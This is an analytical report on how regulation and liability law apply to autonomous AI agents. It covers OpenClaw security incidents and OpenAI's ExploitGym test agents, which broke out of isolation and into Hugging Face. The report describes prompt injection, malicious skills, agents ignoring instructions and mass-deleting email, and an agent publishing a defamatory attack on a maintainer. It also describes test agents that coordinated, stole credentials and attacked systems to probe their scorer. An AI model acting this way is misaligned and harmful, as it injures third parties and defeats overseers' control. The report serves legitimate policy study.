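# Governing autonomous AI agents: how existing regulation, liability law and cross-border rules hold up

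## What is an AI agent, and why does it strain rules written for other software?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. Definitions differ from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, set four working conditions rather than choose an existing definition. A product had to be able to do most of a task on its own, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, handle vague requests across different kinds of task, and change its surroundings, which in practice meant having write access to a computer.

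Write access is probably the condition that matters most legally. Staufer and colleagues note that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote. An agent with write access can cause harm directly. People who wrote rules for earlier software could mostly assume that a person would come between the software's output and any harm.

### One trip, booked two ways

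Suppose someone wants four nights in Lisbon for under £600. A chatbot answers with text listing some flights, a few hotels and perhaps current prices from a web search. The traveller then opens the airline's site, checks the price, accepts the terms and types in a card number. If the chatbot has invented a hotel, the traveller will usually find out before paying.

Searching the web does not by itself make the chatbot an agent. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which joins the country's competition, financial, data-protection and communications regulators, drew the line elsewhere in a paper on the subject, the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). An agent uses what it finds inside a loop of planning and acting, and so completes a task of many steps. With an agent, the traveller types the same request and goes to lunch, and the software works through something like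 this:

1. It splits the goal into smaller jobs, and reads the traveller's calendar and old booking emails for dates and preferences.
2. It opens travel sites and compares offers. The words on those pages reach the model as text, including any that a stranger has planted there to make the agent follow the stranger's instructions. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection.
3. It picks a hotel, accepts the hotel's terms and pays with a stored card.
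4. It waits for the hotel to confirm, then buys the flight.
5. It sends passport details to the airline and emails the traveller's colleagues about the absence.
6. It stores what it has learned for the next trip.

The traveller made one decision, but that list includes several legally separate acts, among them two contracts, two payments and at least one disclosure of personal data. The DRCF calls this "action bundling", and asks whether consumers can tell clearly what they have delegated and when the agent will come back to them.

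The traveller at least chose to use the agent. Suppose that during step 2 it also tried to book a small guesthouse, and a fault made it reserve and abandon the same rooms thirty times over a holiday weekend. The guesthouse owner is an affected third party, meaning someone who is harmed by an agent but has no contract with anyone who built or ran it. Terms of service and refund rights do little for the owner.

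### The people behind one open-source agent

If the traveller used ChatGPT Agent, the guesthouse owner would have an obvious company to write to. OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it and, as Staufer and colleagues point out, can see the setting in which the agent runs. With OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, these functions are split among people who may never have heard of one another.

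The model developer is the company that trained the underlying AI model. The framework maintainer is the person or group that writes and publishes the agent framework, the software that connects a model to tools, memory and accounts so that it can act. OpenClaw is an agent framework that can run on Claude, GPT or Gemini, on Chinese models such as Qwen, Kimi and GLM, or on a model installed on the user's own hardware. *Governance by Design* (2026), a paper on institutions for large populations of agents, says OpenClaw includes a memory that persists over time and a scheduler called Heartbeat. A scheduler lets an agent start work without a new request.

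A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that gives an agent a new ability. In OpenClaw, it is a folder containing a file of instructions on how the agent should use its tools. (OpenClaw also has plugins, which add new capabilities to the running program. The distinction rarely matters here, because both can bring a stranger's work into the agent.) Users can install skills from ClawHub, a public registry that had more than 40,000 entries by April 2026, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents by their design. OpenClaw's documentation page *Skills* tells users to "treat third-party skills as untrusted code" and to read them before switching them on, but it is unknown how many users do so.

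The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it access and goals. In the Lisbon case that is the traveller, who may know nothing about software but has still made some technical choices by default. One is where the agent's tools run. In OpenClaw's main session, they run directly on the host machine unless the operator sets up a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. The next parties are the services the agent interacts with, such as the email provider, the card company and the airline, and the last is the affected third party.

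None of these people sees everything that happened. The developer of a hosted model receives the requests sent to it, but may not know what the agent did with the answers. The maintainer of a program that runs on other people's computers ordinarily sees nothing. The skill's author may be known only by a pseudonym. The operator sees the result but cannot inspect the model. Regulators and academics call this the "many hands problem". Staufer and colleagues found it beyond open-source software, in commercial products for building office agents, where the platform's seller cannot foresee every use and the business customer cannot inspect the model.

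### What "open-source" covers

The word applies to only some of these layers. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists OpenClaw under the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code but disclaims any warranty. That licence doesn't determine whether the underlying model is open. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 23 were fully closed and 7 had published their framework, yet almost all of the 30 relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. An operator may therefore be able to read all of the framework's code but not inspect the model that chooses the actions, which runs on a company's servers.

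The alternative is a model with downloadable weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model and modify it. An "open" model is harder to inspect than an open framework, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, and the developer may keep the training data private. Skills are the easiest layer to read, since their instructions are written in ordinary language. The airline's booking system is closed to everyone but the airline.

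The choice of model may affect enforcement more than the framework's licence does. A company that hosts a model can suspend an account and hand over records, but a developer can do neither once people have copied the model's weights onto their own machines.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much an agent does alone also varies, and the DRCF sorts AI services into five levels.

| Level | What the system does |
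|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Does only what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising a document, with no memory or outside actions |
| 2. Assistant | Plans a few steps and uses approved tools such as a calendar, but leaves execution to the user |
| 3. Operator | Handles a bounded workflow from start to finish once the user authorises it, such as submitting an expense claim |
| 4. Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions |
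| 5. Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps under a budget limit or kill switch |

The DRCF's third label, "operator", refers to the software, whereas elsewhere in this report the operator is the person who sets the software running. The Lisbon agent belongs at level 3. The law firm Ashurst argues in its note *DRCF* that the regulatory implications grow at higher levels, since a system that summarises a document raises very different questions from one that pays expenses and shares personal data with third parties.

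In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at levels 2 and 3 and described the top two levels as still largely theoretical. That was already debatable. Staufer and colleagues, looking at products available at the end of 2025, put browser agents at levels 4 and 5 of a different five-step scale, which measures how much is left for the user to do. They also found six office products that could run with no human involved during the task, triggered by, for example, an incoming email. An expense workflow that runs unattended is only an "operator" on the DRCF's scale, because its job is narrow, but it can be at the top of Staufer's because nobody is watching it. Staufer's scale is arguably more useful after an incident, since a court or regulator will want to know whether a person could have stepped in.

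The DRCF regulators' joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents, whose use they expect to grow. In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026), the four regulators set out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

### Where the older rules fit badly

UK regulators hold that existing law covers AI agents and that a system's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation using it. Few legal scholars would dispute this in principle, but there is disagreement about whether the rules work in practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) attributes the difficulty mainly to how poorly the rules fit agents, and less to whether the rules cover them. It argues that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes that one can draw a boundary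 around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides neatly among defined roles.

An open-source agent upsets all of this because its boundary changes whenever the operator installs a skill or connects another account, and its risks depend on where it is used. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system was then moved to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A regulator who had tested it in Anthropic's offices would have learned little about how it would behave at the *Journal*.

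Ordinary software also has many authors, and companies have built products from strangers' open-source code for decades. With an agent, though, the particular act that does the harm may be one that no person chose. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts held in March 2026, argues that accountability is hard even though regulation exists, because the law assigns duties to particular roles and sectors that do not match an agent's work from beginning to end.

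### Four kinds of rule, four questions

The rules that might apply fall into four groups. The first group requires people who build, supply or use a system to take precautions before harm occurs. The AI Act is the main example, with separate duties for "providers", who place a system or model on the market, and "deployers", who use a system professionally. The second group imposes liability after harm. Under negligence, people must pay if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they must pay even if they took it.

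Laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act also impose duties on platforms. These duties apply to any hosting service, meaning one that stores material supplied by its users, such as a code repository or a marketplace for skills. The last group is cooperation between states, which ranges from sharing evidence to issuing joint, non-binding advice. For example, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have urged organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

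Four questions then test each rule.

A rule may not cover the actor or conduct in question. For example, it may apply to the company that trained the model but not to an outside developer who wrote a skill the agent uses. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that third parties who make agents' tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act, which leaves their responsibilities mostly to contract.

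*Can the victim or a regulator identify the responsible person?* The guesthouse owner has only web server records to work from. Only 7 of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues published the stable identifiers and network addresses that let a website recognise them, and 6 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they came from. Jenkins and colleagues warn that even when the operator is known, another company may hold the logs needed to explain what went wrong.

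An agent can finish a chain of actions before a supervisor has reviewed the first one. Regulators are even slower. Under the AI Act, they get much of their information from reports filed before a product reaches the market, when nobody yet knows which accounts or tools people will give it.

The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are established, but collecting a fine from a foreign firm is much harder than claiming authority over it. Of the 30 agents, 21 came from companies incorporated in the United States and 5 from companies in China. An individual maintainer or skill author abroad may be even harder to reach than these companies.

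A rule can apply to a case and still be impossible to use. Negligence law, for example, covers almost anyone, but it does not help a guesthouse owner who cannot find out whose agent caused the harm.

### What an incident can test

Real incidents are a fair test of such rules because the facts are already fixed. A particular agent with particular permissions did something to a particular person, and the test is whether the rule lets that person or a regulator do something about it. Incidents rarely combine a solvent defendant, complete logs and a single country, though all three are easy to assume when discussing agents in general.

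Public cases give little indication of how often agents cause harm. They come to light because a victim noticed, a company disclosed them or a journalist looked into them, and nobody has a reliable count of uneventful runs for comparison. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents they surveyed. They also found that 25 of the 30 disclosed no results from internal safety testing, so the lack of reports for the other 22 may reflect good engineering or undisclosed problems. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so they could not determine which.

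Incidents also cannot show what a rule has prevented. If a thousand operators sandboxed their agents because they feared a lawsuit, those cases would not appear in any record of incidents. When a rule fails on the facts of one incident, the gap can be described, but whether it is worth closing depends partly on how common such facts are, and a handful of publicised cases cannot establish that.

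## What went wrong with open-source agents in 2026?

Most of the publicised incidents with open-source agents involve one program, OpenClaw, and most happened between late January and May 2026. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version as Warelay on 24 November 2025. By early January it was called Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic raised a trademark complaint, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, then OpenClaw on 30 January because he found Moltbot awkward to say.

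The project also became famous that week. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security-ratings firm Bitsight, quotes Steinberger's announcement that his weekend project had drawn 2 million visitors in one week and more than 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars. Steinberger also tried to discourage people from installing it, calling it an unfinished hobby project and saying that "most non-techies should not install this." Another maintainer told users that anyone who couldn't work a command line should stay away. Cruz thinks most people clicked through the warnings.

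In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" and that OpenAI would continue to support it. The non-profit OpenClaw Foundation now runs the project, and released version 2.0 on 30 August. People harmed in January were therefore dealing with free software maintained by one private individual, while later victims could at least write to an organisation. Some companies, including Tencent and Z.ai in China, have also announced paid or hosted services based on the code, and customers of those services can complain to the company that provides them.

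### How it works on the user's machine

An operator installs OpenClaw on a laptop, a spare computer or a rented server, links it to an AI model and talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. It keeps running in the background, as United Nations University (2026) explains. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, it also needs access to email credentials, calendar tokens, browser cookies, files and the terminal, from which a user can give a computer almost any command.

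The agent stores much of what it needs to remember on that machine in plain text. According to the security company Tenable, this includes user profiles, memories and API keys, the passwords that let one program use another service. Anyone who gets into the machine can therefore get into the accounts the operator has connected. Another text file, SOUL.md, describes the personality the agent should adopt. The agent rereads these files each session and can edit them, so its behaviour may drift without anyone deciding that it should.

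The program also decides when to use a skill and how to combine skills. According to Fortune (2026), this distinguishes it from an ordinary app and means that a small mistake in permissions can become serious. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the magazine that the underlying security problems were "pretty classic ones", such as people granting more authority than they realise.

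An employer may not know that it has such an agent. VentureBeat points out that company security tools cannot detect an agent running on an employee's own device, and that the agent acts within the employee's actual permissions. Cruz found OpenClaw installations on the networks of healthcare, finance, insurance and government organizations.

### Installations open to the internet

OpenClaw has a control panel, a web page where the operator gives the agent orders. Many operators put theirs on the public internet so they could reach it from anywhere, and security firms began counting the exposed panels.

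The lowest count of exposed OpenClaw instances comes from Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln, who searched Shodan, a public index of internet-connected devices, according to the blog HackingPassion. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) identified control panels by the titles of their web pages. Cruz scanned the whole internet once a day on the program's default port, the numbered channel on which it listens. The highest figures come from SecurityScorecard, whose total kept rising as journalists covered it, from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports a later count by Censys.

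| Date (2026) | Installations | Method |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 January | Over 1,800 | O'Reilly's search of the Shodan index |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, by web page title |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Cruz, distinct installations across daily scans |
| About 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, internet-wide scanning; 28,663 internet addresses |
| February, later reading | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's running total |
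| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys, installations that answered a probe that day |

These figures all count panels that a stranger could find, and a stranger could use far fewer of them. Most of the panels Censys saw still required a token, a kind of password. HackingPassion reports that eight of the panels in O'Reilly's search had no authentication. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), an incident-database entry with a machine-written summary, reports that all 1,800 leaked sensitive data, but O'Reilly's search does not support that.

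The trend is also uncertain. CyberDesserts treats the March figure as a sharp fall from February's peak, and it is less than half of SecurityScorecard's 135,000. But the March figure is nearly three times what Censys itself found in January. The January search used the two older product names, so it may well have missed installations that already showed the new one.

Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy installation and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, while the more sophisticated ones ignored the AI model and attacked the program around it. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breach activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but that doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw. In *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, SecurityScorecard concluded that the immediate danger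 lay in access rather than autonomy. That seems right for these cases, which are fairly conventional break-ins except that the intruder also gains control of an assistant with access to someone's email.

According to Cruz, operators were mostly responsible for exposing their agents to outside connections. During setup, they could choose where the program listens, and one option was the local machine only. Safe remote access takes extra work, so people chose the setting that accepts connections from anywhere. When the program blocked insecure connections with an error message, they looked for a way to turn the block off.

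The maintainers made it easier than necessary to run the program insecurely. Before the release that introduced the OpenClaw name, an operator could run it with no password, and after that release Cruz could still set the password to "a". Tenable describes a separate flaw that let outsiders skip the login when the program ran behind a common type of web server. O'Reilly, the publisher, claims that the default configuration accepted connections from anywhere without authentication, but Censys says the program listens only locally by default. The disagreement matters legally because the case against a maker is much stronger if its product is unsafe by default than if users have to make it unsafe.

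Other flaws could be exploited even if the operator had not been careless. Tenable lists three in the code itself. In one, a researcher at the firm depthfirst combined two weaknesses to run commands on someone else's agent. O'Reilly reports another flaw, disclosed in early March, that let an attacker take over an agent once its user had visited a web page. An operator whose agent was taken over this way would have a fair complaint against the maintainer.

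Some of the design choices remained after the first bad publicity. When OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August, *The Register* found that it still did not turn on the sandbox by default or encrypt stored passwords and keys. By then, the Dutch data-protection authority had warned the public about such agents, and Chinese authorities had restricted OpenClaw's use in state bodies.

### Malicious skills

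In early February, the security firm Koi examined all 2,857 skills on the ClawHub registry and found that 341, or about 12 per cent, were malicious. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov did the work with help from an OpenClaw agent named Alex (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi (2026) published the results in the agent's voice but says Yomtov validated every finding.

A single campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills. Its skills posed as useful tools, such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers, and came with instructions to install extra software first. On Apple computers that software was Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and that collects passwords, browser data, documents and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than twice as many as two weeks earlier. The registry had grown to more than 10,700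 skills, and the malicious share had fallen below 8 per cent.

The remaining six skills were probably harder for users to protect themselves against. Two worked as advertised but contained a backdoor hidden among hundreds of lines of ordinary code. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outsider. Few users who followed OpenClaw's advice to read a skill before using it would have spotted these.

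ClawHub responded by adding automatic screening. Unit 42 (2026), the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked between February and May. Two installed password-stealing software on Apple computers in much the same way as the February campaign, and one of these had passed the registry's own audit. Another evaded the scanners through a simple packaging trick.

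The last two contained little that a virus scanner would recognise, because they worked through the agent's ordinary abilities. One offered advice on banks, brokers and currency exchanges, and told the agent to use links that paid the author a commission. The author could change the recommendations at any time by editing a file on an outside server. The other got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in its author's wallet before the launch of a new token, which the author had bought first at the lowest price. Unit 42 points out that outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated purchases for real demand. These affected third parties would have no reason to suspect that OpenClaw was involved.

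OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted all five skills. In June, ClawHub added another layer of screening with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Platform law governs how much a marketplace must do to check what it hosts, but these facts at least show that the registry's managers knew about the problem from February.

Both investigators sell protection against the threats they describe, and Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's product among its own, so they aren't fully independent of each other. But other firms found the same thing. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender, which judged about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed in the early weeks to be malicious, and Trend Micro, which separately confirmed the spread of Atomic Stealer. These figures count malicious skills, including any that nobody installed and that therefore did no harm, so they don't show how many victims there were.

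### The Moltbook database

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in late January, just as OpenClaw was becoming popular. Operators told their agents to open accounts there, and the agents posted, commented and messaged each other. Schlicht said that AI had written all of the site's code.

On 31 January researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anybody on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that it contained 1.5 million tokens that gave control of agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages from 4,060 conversations. Some of the messages contained keys to unrelated services such as OpenAI's, which agents had sent one another on the assumption that nobody else could see them. Jamieson O'Reilly found the same fault independently.

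Wiz traced the exposure to one missing database setting. Its researchers contacted Schlicht's team at 21:48 UTC, and the last hole was closed at 01:00 after four rounds of fixes. Wiz deleted the data it had seen. It doesn't report that anyone else copied the data, though anyone could have done so without logging in.

The ability to change posts may have been the more dangerous part of the fault. Thousands of agents were reading the site, some with access to their operators' email and files, and an outsider could have planted a prompt injection in any post. A fault at one small company could therefore have caused harm through machines all over the world whose owners had made no mistake in their own settings.

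Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, and that a person could post while pretending to be an agent. Moltbook posts therefore may not show what agents do unprompted. The same doubt applies to most stories about agents that "went rogue".

### Acts nobody asked for

In some incidents, the agent did something its own operator had not wanted, even though no intruder was involved. Most of the evidence comes from the operators, who have an obvious reason to play down their part.

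In early February Bloomberg reported that an OpenClaw agent had sent about 500 unwanted messages to a software engineer, the engineer's spouse and other contacts after the engineer gave it access to the messages on an Apple device. The contacts had not agreed to any of this. The fault might lie with the engineer, for choosing a particular setting, or with the program's developers, for how it handled incoming messages.

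Later that month Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had started deleting Yue's email in bulk despite an instruction to ask before acting. Orders to stop, sent from a phone, had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to end it. According to Yue, the mailbox was too large for the model to process at once, so the program condensed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to ask first. If so, the framework was at least partly at fault, since an operator who gives a clear safety instruction can reasonably expect the software to keep it. Yue had already tested the agent on a smaller mailbox, as a careful operator would be advised to do, but the problem did not appear there.

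Jack Luo, a student, told an agent to explore what it could do and to join sites for agents. Luo later found that it had created a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible partners. Luo said the profile was not an accurate portrayal. The news agency AFP also found a MoltMatch profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without the model's consent.

Some users also ran up unexpected costs in the first weeks, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The person who set the agent running usually bears these costs.

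### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The best-documented case of harm to an outsider concerns matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. In February a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, closed the proposal because the project requires a human who can show they understand any new code. By 12 February the account had replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh (Willison, 2026).

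The post ran to about 1,100 words. Shambaugh, its target, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent searched his past work and personal information for material, presented invented details as fact, and accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". He calls the post defamatory. He responded within hours and believes he limited the damage, partly because he already knew how these agents worked. He also worries that an employer's AI system will one day find the post and treat it as true.

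Shambaugh had nobody to complain to, because the agent ran on its unknown operator's own machine and no company could switch it off. He appealed for the operator to come forward. Meanwhile, the agent apologised and kept sending code to other projects.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the episode a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh described the operator's disclosures in a later post. The agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw all of its activity. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it reported comments from other programmers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator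 denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

The operator was fairly careful, judged by the usual security advice. The sandbox and separate accounts kept the operator's own data safe, but they didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish anything about other people. Much of the guidance on running agents safely is similarly biased toward protecting the operator.

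The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down, to hold strong opinions, to champion free speech and not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. Some lines have a human's spelling mistakes, others read like AI writing, and the operator did not know when a few lines had appeared, so the agent may have written part of the file itself.

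Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human did everything without an agent. The best evidence for autonomy is the activity log in an earlier post, which shows the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack coming 8 hours in. But the log covers only GitHub, and an operator could have sent private instructions at any point. Nobody can check the operator's statement either. The percentages are one informed victim's judgement, and a court would want the operator's messages and the model providers' records.

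Shambaugh argues that how the post came about doesn't matter, because easy, untraceable harassment is a threat in every case. That is a fair warning to the public, but in a lawsuit the difference matters a great deal. An operator who ordered the post is in roughly the position of anyone who pays someone else to write a smear. If the operator merely wrote a combative personality file and stopped monitoring the agent, the complaint is carelessness, and the two sides will argue over whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the post. Carelessness is harder to show if the agent itself wrote the combative lines in that file.

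### Sorting the cases by cause

In this table, "agent's own choice" means only that no person selected the particular act, whatever happened inside the model.

| Incident | Main cause | Contributing causes | First person to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels | Operator's carelessness | Weak password rules, login flaw | Operator |
| Takeover through flaws in the code | Flaw in the framework | Hostile outsider | Intruder, then maintainer |
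| Malicious skills | Hostile outsider | Weak screening by the registry | Skill's author, then registry |
| Moltbook database | Carelessness of an outside service | Operators and agents sharing keys | Moltbook's owner |
| Some 500 messages | Unclear: operator's settings or framework | Broad access to contacts | Operator |
| Deleted email | Probably a flaw in the framework | Limits of the model | Maintainer |
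| Dating profile | Agent's own choice | Very broad instructions | Operator |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Probably the agent's own choice | Combative personality file, no supervision | Operator |

Moltbook was a separate business with a badly configured database, so it doesn't fit a scheme that includes only operators, frameworks, intruders and agents. A lawyer would treat its data leak much like any other.

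Liability is hard to assign when the harm came from the agent's own choice, because an agent has no money or legal personality and the claim has to be made against a person. The operator is the obvious candidate, having picked the goal and granted the access, though the claim is weakened because Luo's loose instructions were not obviously unreasonable at the time. The maintainer could be blamed for building a program that acts without asking for approval, and the model developer for training a model that would write the attack.

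In several rows of the table, the operator is also the victim. Yue lost only Yue's own email, and most people who installed a malicious skill had their own passwords stolen. These operators can argue over contracts and licence terms, including the warranty disclaimer. Affected third parties, such as Shambaugh or the engineer's contacts, never accepted those terms, which should help them in principle, but they start with less information. Shambaugh learned the facts of his case only because the operator chose to talk, and he still does not know the operator's name.

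The last column doesn't list model developers, although every one of these agents ran on a model that someone had developed. Public accounts of the incidents rarely identify the model. In Shambaugh's case, the operator regularly switched between providers, so even a full confession might not show whose model wrote the post.

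## What happened when laboratories' own agents broke into outside systems?

Scott Shambaugh still does not know who ran the agent that attacked him. In a second group of incidents, made public from July 2026 onwards, the operators identified themselves. Leading AI laboratories and one government institute had been running tests in which their agents reached real people and organisations. The laboratories had also trained the models involved, so the developer and the operator were the same company.

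### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious case was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, because those would have masked the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got past that isolation.

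The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's later reconstruction.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July | First action against Hugging Face, at 02:28 UTC |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
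| 13 July | Hugging Face's security team cuts network access; last action at 14:14 UTC |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, and says it has reported the intrusion to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
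| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion a week before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. When it went to the police, it could describe the attacker only as an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. On 17 July OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the intrusion, was still asking Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe.

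The two companies traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so the company might eventually have identified the source alone. A smaller victim would have found this harder. Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. When they tried commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the material, so they ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

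The starting date in the table is open to dispute. On 13 May, during an unrelated training run, an OpenAI agent used a Hugging Face user's access token already exposed online. On 26 May other agents used six such tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the breach, but a lawyer might well date the first unauthorised access to May.

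### The agents and the harm

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its tests, each a separate run of a model. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluation group, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

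The agents ran their own commands on 41 production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets, and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained some private data, including a large file from one user's account, and copied part of what they had taken into public datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution.

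Some of the affected third parties had even less to do with the test. The agents stored stolen credentials using somebody's account on another company's platform, which OpenAI does not name. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud-computing service.

None of this helped the agents. METR found that they had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden strings, but believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the strings. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check.

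OpenAI says "no human directed" the attack. But many agents recognised that it was outside their assigned task, and one wrote in its reasoning that it was "arguably unauthorized". The same note from a human intruder would give a prosecutor good evidence of intent, but it is much less clear whose intent an agent's reasoning could prove.

### What OpenAI might have known earlier

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

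OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says the leaders handling the July outage did not realise that agents had been communicating, or what that implied. Someone suing for negligence would probably focus on the restart, because by then the company had seen its agents defeat its controls at least once and chose to continue.

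The public record is much fuller than in any OpenClaw case, though OpenAI decided much of what went into it. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work. It also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions.

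OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. This omission matters legally because a court would want to see whether anyone had told the agents to leave outside systems alone.

### Break-ins that the victims had missed

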